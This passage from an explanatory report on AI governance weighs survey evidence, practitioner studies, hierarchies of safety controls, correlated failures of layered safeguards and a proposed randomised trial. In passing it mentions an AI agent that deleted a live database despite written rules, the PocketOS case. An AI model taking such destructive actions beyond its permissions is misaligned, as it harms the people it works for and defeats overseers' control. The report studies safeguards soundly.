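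Press coverage can slant survey results further. Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in early 2026. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% "lack full confidence" that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten executives said their company couldn't pass. But the 78% would include executives who were fairly confident of passing.

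Survey sponsors can also benefit from describing governance as a burden. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells compliance software, thought governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. One such project was enough for a respondent to be counted, even if the review had delayed a harmful release.

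In 2025, EY asked 975 senior executives to match controls to the AI risks they address, and only 12% answered correctly. Many executives who vouch for their company's controls in surveys may therefore not know what the controls do.

### What researchers find among staff

Studies of people who build AI products get closer to daily practice. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 such studies is the fullest summary. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so this evidence also has industry ties. The team started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. They also searched wider collections such as PubMed, reading the first 300 results for each query. Then they followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers.

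The review included only peer-reviewed papers that studied people working on AI in industry, through methods such as interviews, surveys and workshops. It excluded tests of a tool without human participants, and studies confined to government developers or academics. Two members of the research team annotated the papers, and the team grouped the findings into themes. The papers date from 2019 to August 2025, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most of the papers concerned predictive models such as credit scores, and the team calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where pressures may be different.

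In the early studies, companies largely improvised their work on responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. Many teams did no fairness testing. On other teams, a developer came across a bias "by happenstance", or a few colleagues arranged an informal test after "water cooler conversations". Companies often acted only after a public scandal.

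From 2023, researchers found set procedures and specialised jobs more often. Some teams now consider unfair effects while they are still deciding what a model should predict, the stage at which someone could have questioned the health-risk score's use of cost. Some companies include the quality of documentation in staff's performance targets. The best evidence that attitudes changed comes from interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which indicated a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons over time involve different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may come from whom researchers chose to interview.

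Several studies in finance, healthcare and recruitment found that companies required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to run them. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people responsible for this work lack knowledge or training. Engineers may not understand how two measures of fairness differ, and lawyers and designers struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can carry out. Generative AI has made this work harder, because a chatbot can produce endless different outputs and it is often unclear which groups they might harm.

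More than 120 papers also report that companies put building and releasing products ahead of responsible AI work. Product teams usually set the timetable, so the people checking for harm get whatever time is left. Some interviewees said their tests were superficial and that they would have done them properly with another few weeks. Others said managers resisted when their findings threatened to delay a launch. Burnout was common, and some staff moved to projects with better support. Start-ups had the least time and money for this work.

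More than 100 papers mention the poor fit between tools and teams' work. Many guidelines are too general for developers to apply in their daily work. Fairness software mostly measures a finished model's predictions and gives little help with choosing or labelling the data. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a tool or process for a particular product, industry or stage of development. Researchers and practitioners developed some of these together, including Farsight, the tool that suggests possible harms.

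These counts show that the complaints are widespread, but a problem reported in 120 of 161 papers doesn't necessarily affect 75% of firms. A paper may count because a few of its interviewees mentioned the problem. People who agree to an hour's interview about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do and are more likely to notice when managers neglect it. The interviews explain how a safeguard fails in practice but can't measure how often. Only two of the papers are controlled experiments, so this evidence also can't establish whether better-supported staff release fewer harmful systems.

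Practitioners found that legal duties were often the most effective argument for persuading managers, sometimes even before the duties came into force. Customer requests for explanations also helped, because they gave that work a commercial purpose. But Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but do not change its decisions. EY found that nearly every company has a policy and almost half have bypassed their own governance, which is what one would expect if symbolic compliance were common.

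### Do firms with better governance have fewer failures?

Several publishers report that firms with AI governance do better. EY reported in 2025 that firms with a defined set of responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than less prepared ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* credits the hiring and empowering of senior governance staff with "fewer issues using AI". The September 2025 release from EY (2025) more cautiously describes good practice as "correlated" with performance. It also reports that firms that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether that means a rise from 50% to 67% or from 10% to 13%.

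Firms' failure records are hard to compare because careful firms find more of their own failures. An insurer that waits for complaints about its AI can have a better record than one that checks a sample of decisions every week, even if the first harms more customers. In EY's September 2026 survey, Neely reports, 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. Companies without such reviews had probably missed similar ones.

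A firm may also have appointed its governance team because something went wrong, as with the approval boards in DORA's surveys.

Differences in funding can make governance programmes look more effective than they are. Well-funded firms might be more likely to have a programme, and also fail less often because they can afford better engineers and newer software. Firms with programmes would then have fewer failures even if the programmes had no effect.

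| Firms | Failures with a programme | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Poorly funded | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 14 of 100 (14%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The programme made no difference to either kind of firm in the upper rows, yet in the bottom row firms with a programme fail 46% less often. A survey that doesn't collect budget data can produce only the bottom row. IBM's comparison of breaches with and without access controls had a similar weakness.

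Grant Thornton's results look like an example of this. Among firms that had fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing an audit and 58% reported revenue growth, from AI or otherwise. Among firms still running pilots, the figures were 7% and 15%. Good governance may have helped the first group grow, but growth may equally have paid for the governance, and firms with years of experience would probably do better on both. The same executives answered both questions, so optimists would tend to answer both favourably.

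The choice of outcome also matters. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the past year that needed intervention or repair, according to EY's Chinese-language release, *拥有互联AI智能体控制机制的组织更有可能报告更大的成本节约*. With a figure that high, a yes-or-no question about problems can't separate well-run organisations from badly run ones. The figure was 36% in the September survey, which asked about incidents with material negative effects. The English release of the later survey, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), highlights money saved, which doesn't measure harm avoided.

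A firm planning to introduce a new review in 40 product teams could run a better test by randomising the order in which they start, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. It could also have people outside those teams check a sample of every team's decisions for errors, so that a team couldn't improve its record by looking less hard for its own mistakes.

A change in the law can let researchers compare the firms it covers with similar firms it doesn't. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Because the rule applied to careful and careless firms alike, the difference is harder to attribute to which firms chose to report. Compulsory reporting on AI risks could allow the same kind of study, provided someone outside the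 companies measured the harm.

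## Which of the three groups does most to prevent harm?

Controlled experiments on AI safeguards are scarce, so any ranking of the three groups has to rely on evidence from factories and hospitals. Many safety engineers favour designs that work without anyone's attention. Others put culture and incentives first, because an organisation that doesn't care about safety will leave its other safeguards unused. Caetano and colleagues suggest the three groups depend on one another.

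### Designs that don't rely on attention

People forget, get tired and give in to pressure, so a safeguard that needs someone to notice a problem will sometimes fail. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, ranks five kinds of measure and puts three at the top because they work "without significant human interaction". The table adds possible equivalents for a bank's lending model.

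| Level | In a workplace | For a lending model | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Leave the decision to loan officers | Decide not to automate |
| Substitution | Switch from solvent-based to plant-based ink | Replace an unreadable model with a few readable rules | Check that the replacement has no new faults |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier around a machine | Have software refuse a release if errors in any age group exceed a limit | Choose the limit |
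| Administrative controls | Train staff and rotate jobs | Train staff, use checklists and hold reviews | Follow the procedure every time |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves and respirators | Ask applicants to check their own data | Protect themselves |

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, ranks actions to improve patient safety in a similar way. AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research, includes a version of this ranking in its *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*. In that version, forcing functions are among the stronger actions, checklists are intermediate, and training, new policies and double checks are among the weaker ones. NCPS, the department's patient safety centre, describes the stronger actions as "not reliant on individual memory/vigilance".

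The PocketOS case supports this view. Written rules failed to protect the live database, but a token without delete permission would have protected it even on a busy day or under a manager who cared little about safety.

Not every technical tool ranks highly, however. A dashboard or a model card helps only if someone reads it, notices the problem and acts. The Veterans Affairs list classes better documentation as only an intermediate action and warnings as weaker actions. Its stronger actions include simplifying a process and "tangible involvement and action by leadership", which belongs to people and culture. The rankings therefore support forcing functions more than they support technical tools as a group. Caetano and colleagues' twelve measures don't include forcing functions.

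### What tests of the ranking have found

In the broadest test, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to reduce accidents. Engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Programmes that combined several measures across an organisation had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls. Efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects over short periods, and training alone was ineffective.

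The review supports engineering controls more firmly than it supports any ranking of the measures below them. Of its 100 studies, only 16 were randomised trials and about a third were of high quality. Evidence on training, safety climate, administrative controls and audits was limited or insufficient. The search for studies ended in July 2015, and the accidents all involved physical injury. An engineer can fit a guard to a saw because the danger from the blade is obvious, but the harm from a lending model may be much harder to foresee.

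In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (2008), Mills, Neily and colleagues followed up 993 actions that Veterans Affairs hospitals had planned after medication errors and near misses. They asked the hospitals' patient safety managers to rate how well each action had worked. Among 560 actions that had been fully carried out and evaluated, new equipment and forcing functions or alerts were associated with better ratings, and training with worse ones. But these correlations were only about 0.1 in size, so each kind of action accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in the ratings.

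Improvement correlated much more closely with whether a hospital had carried out an action at all (r = 0.46). This is partly because a plan that nobody carries out can't help. But new equipment and software were the hardest actions to carry out, so a hospital might gain more from using a checklist than from planning a forcing function it never installs. The managers were rating their own hospitals' work, and only 23% of the outcome measures tracked effects on patients.

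Some researchers reject applying the NIOSH ranking to hospitals. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 measures that clinical teams had planned in four British hospitals. Thirty-five were administrative, and therefore weak by the ranking. These ranged from training to a trolley that kept sepsis equipment in one place. Liberati and colleagues argue that broad categories hide large differences in quality, because a lecture and a realistic team rehearsal both count as training. They also think a measure's success depends on how well it fits the hazard and whether influential staff support it. If people don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more good than new equipment.

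The study gives good reason to distrust the categories. But it did not measure whether the 35 administrative measures worked, so it doesn't show that measures near the bottom of the ranking are effective.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

A guard makes it safer to cut wood, which is the right job for a saw, but an AI system may have been given the wrong job. The hospital that used the health-risk score automatically put forward every patient above a threshold, so nobody had to remember to refer them. Safety engineers recommend this kind of design, but here it applied the wrong target to everyone.

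Developers of general-purpose models also find it harder to remove a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers justify the safety of their most capable models, puts eliminating hazards first but notes that developers may be unable to. When they can't, they have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting who can use the model or adding guardrails.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be the closest equivalent to removing a hazard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but doesn't reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but determined users can often restore it. The paper therefore questions whether developers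 can rank measures for these models by effectiveness in advance.

The hierarchy works best for AI when developers can say exactly what must never happen, such as an agent deleting live data, and less well when people disagree about what the system should do.

### The case for culture and incentives

Someone has to choose a forcing function, pay for it and resist requests to switch it off. Organisations often choose something weaker. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) used the Veterans Affairs ranking to rate 39 recommendations by England's national patient safety investigators. It rated 36 as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. Investigators said they had softened recommendations because the organisations receiving them had called them unachievable.

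Elimination, the top level of the NIOSH hierarchy, is a management decision. Caetano and colleagues recount that in 2020, after public pressure over facial recognition, IBM announced it would no longer offer facial recognition products, and Amazon suspended police use of its own for a year. Better monitoring or a stricter checklist could have informed those decisions, but executives had to accept the lost sales.

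Safeguards also achieve little without support, as with Robodebt's legal advice and perhaps Ontario's surgical checklists. In Mills and colleagues' study, hospitals with stronger support from senior leaders tended to carry out more of their planned actions (correlation 0.31) and to report more improvement (0.25).

All this is good evidence that safeguards need managers' support, but weaker evidence that a firm should spend its next £100,000 on culture. If managers already take risk seriously, the firm may gain more from adding a test it lacks. Well-meaning people can also miss hidden faults. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, engineers had incentives to predict accurately, but most of the bias came from their data. Access limits also stay in place until someone removes them, even if a new chief executive quickly changes what the company rewards.

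### Why the groups may need one another

Caetano and colleagues write that work on people or processes "may be ineffective without complementary technical practices or tools". Technical practices and tools may also be ineffective without work on people or processes. For example, an alarm does no good if the manager ignores it.

Dyreborg and colleagues' results for combined programmes support this view, but also suggest that it matters which measures are combined. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that current risk management techniques have flaws but can offer much stronger protection when used in layers.

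Many experts also favour broad programmes. For *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 20 specialists whether they agreed with the title's claim, and 17 did. These are opinions, and some of the panellists run such programmes. Several also defined a mature programme so broadly that it would be surprising if it didn't help. The panel did not compare culture, processes and tools. Richard Benjamins of Telefónica agreed with the claim but warned that an organisation might not act on a problem it had found, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model".

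"Depending on one another" can mean two very different things. Suppose three measures work 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, independently of one another. If each can stop a fault by itself, a fault gets through only when all three miss it:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

But if a test has to find the fault, a manager has to read the result, and a committee has to block the release, all three steps must succeed to stop the fault. With success rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, that happens only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of the time, so 79% of faults get through. Managers who believe they have three layers of protection may have only one, which fails if any of the three steps fails.

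### When one cause disables every safeguard

The 6% figure also assumes that the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Deadline pressure can break that assumption. Engineers skip tests, the review committee skims the file and staff keep their doubts to themselves, all in the same week. If this disables all three safeguards in one release in ten, the share of faults that get through is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154, or 15.4%.

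These figures are illustrative and don't come from real firms, but they allow a comparison of possible improvements.

| Change | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that catches 50%, but not under deadline pressure | 12.7% |
| Improve the best safeguard from 70% to 90% | 11.8% |
| Halve the number of releases under deadline pressure | 10.7% |
| Make one safeguard perfect, except under deadline pressure | 10.0% |
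| Add a fourth safeguard that catches 50%, even under deadline pressure | 7.7% |
| Remove the deadline pressure | 6.0% |

Halving the pressure does more good than the large improvement to the best safeguard. Even a perfect safeguard leaves 10% of faults if the team abandons it whenever a deadline is close. A mediocre one that nobody can skip does better, which is a strong argument for automatic blocks. The arithmetic therefore supports having managers reduce the pressure by changing deadlines and rewards, or having engineers build safeguards that keep working under it.

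Removing a shared cause isn't always the better choice. If *d* is the share of releases under pressure and *m* is the share of faults that all the safeguards miss in normal conditions, the total that gets through is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*.

Perfect safeguards would leave a fraction *d* of faults, and removing the pressure would leave a fraction *m*. If pressure affected only one release in 50, perfect safeguards would leave 2% of faults and removing the pressure would leave 6%. Cost also matters, because delaying a launch may cost less than improving a test, or far more.

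A firm that evaluates its safeguards one at a time could easily overlook the shared cause. Over a year that includes the rushed releases, the three safeguards would catch 63%, 54% and 45% of faults. Multiplying their miss rates would give an estimate of 9.4% of faults getting through, when the true figure is 15.4%. Kroll and colleagues criticise risk estimates that multiply component failure rates in this way. They also criticise the popular "Swiss cheese" picture of layered safeguards, which treats the holes in each layer as random.

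Technical safeguards can share causes of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 10% if they always fail together, but one in ten billion if they fail independently. The paper recommends prioritising techniques whose failures are only weakly correlated with those of others, even over some that fail less often.

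*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this reasoning to software that AI writes, protects and tests. Models with similar training can share blind spots, so one may miss a flaw that a related model introduced. The paper cites research in which more capable models made more similar errors. A firm that uses one model to both write and check a release should therefore add a different kind of check, such as a fixed software test or a review by someone who knows the customers.

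### Matching failures to safeguards

The answer also depends on what the organisation is trying to prevent. Caetano and colleagues match some of their measures to failures of legitimacy, design and execution. For example, they suggest stakeholder engagement for legitimacy and design, but they don't say which of the three groups is best placed to prevent each failure. The judgements in the table are instead based on how past failures happened.

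| Kind of failure | Example | Group best placed to stop it | Help from the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate purpose | Robodebt | People and culture | A legal review that can block the launch |
| Badly specified goal | The health-risk score | Routines and processes, if they bring in people who know the field | Tests that compare the system's outputs with the result people want |
| Faulty operation | The deleted database | Technical practices and tools | An accountable person who responds to alarms; practice in recovery |

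Tools are least useful when a system's purpose is illegitimate, because the system may be working as its owners intended. Making such a system work better can even increase the harm. A dashboard could have shown that Robodebt was raising debts on schedule, but stopping it earlier required officials who would act on the legal advice, or a rule that withheld approval until they did.

People usually notice a badly specified goal when they compare it with knowledge from outside the data. In the 1990s, researchers built a system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. The data scientists found this odd and asked doctors, who explained that hospitals admitted asthmatic patients immediately and watched them closely, so fewer of them died. If hospitals had relied on the system's ratings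 to send these patients home, some could have died.

The developers found that fault by inspecting what the model had learned and then speaking to doctors. A routine can ensure such a conversation on every project, but it still needs curious people and a model they can inspect. The match between design failures and processes is therefore the least certain in the table.

Tools have the clearest advantage against faulty operation, because engineers can often define the fault and a tool can stop it faster than a person could react. But people still have to be accountable for what the software reports. Australia's royal commission into banking examined at least two cases in which errors in automated lending systems persisted for a long time. According to Caetano and colleagues, no accountable person had noticed the errors or taken adequate action.

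Nobody knows how common each kind of failure is, and frequency alone would not show which kind matters most, because some failures affect many more people than others. Sixty operating faults that each harmed 1,000 people would together have affected far fewer people than Robodebt did.

### A study that could compare the groups

The main weakness of surveys such as DORA's is that the firms chose their own safeguards, and random assignment would avoid this. Cowgill and colleagues used random assignment to compare what engineers built, and a large company could also use it to study approvals and live systems.

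Suppose the company has 120 product teams and prepares three packages that cost about the same:

- **People and culture:** performance reviews that reward care, training for each role, and senior managers who publicly support justified delays.
- **Routines and processes:** a harms questionnaire, written escalation triggers and an independent review.
- **Technical practices and tools:** automatic tests for each group of users, narrow permissions, and staged releases with rollback.

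All teams would keep their existing safeguards. The company would randomly assign 15 teams to each of the eight possible combinations of the three packages, from none to all three. Each package would go to 60 of the 120 teams, so every team would contribute to all three comparisons. The company could also test whether, for example, the tools work better in teams that have the new incentives.

If managers refused to leave any team without help, they could introduce the packages in a random order until every team had all three. The Norwegian checklist trial staggered the checklist's introduction this way. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* describes a survey of staff at one of the trial's hospitals about its culture. Between 2009 and 2017, the average score for managers' support for safety rose from 2.83 to 3.15. The hospital had also run a broader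 safety programme, so the checklist may not have caused the rise. An AI study could include a similar survey to see whether new routines or tools change a team's culture.

The researchers should define the outcomes, including harm to real users, and a scale of severity before the study begins. Outside auditors could sample the same number of decisions from every team without knowing which packages each team had.

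Serious harms may be too rare for the study to give a clear answer. If each team makes 20 releases a year, the study covers 2,400. Suppose a package cuts the share of harmful releases from 2% to 1%. The researchers would expect 24 harmful releases among the 1,200 made without the package and 12 among the 1,200 made with it, and would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result.

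Researchers could get more data by planting faults and counting how many each team stops. Each of 120 teams might face six over the year: two proposals with no lawful basis, two badly chosen targets and two operating faults. Software would block any planted release that a team approved, so it would never reach users. If teams normally stop half of the 720 faults, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a package of safeguards that raised that share by 13 percentage points, allowing for some differences between teams. For the same chance of detecting an effect on a single kind of fault, the package would need to raise the share by about 19 points. Testing whether two packages reinforce each other with the same precision would take about four times as many teams.

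The results would apply only to these particular packages, and a poor training course could make the whole people and culture group look weak. Teams also talk to one another, so a good idea could spread to teams meant to go without it. Assigning whole departments would reduce that problem but leave fewer independent units to compare. Illegitimate purposes would be the hardest to test, because refusing an invented proposal puts nobody's career at risk. The study would probably overstate how often staff would refuse a real proposal that a senior manager wanted.
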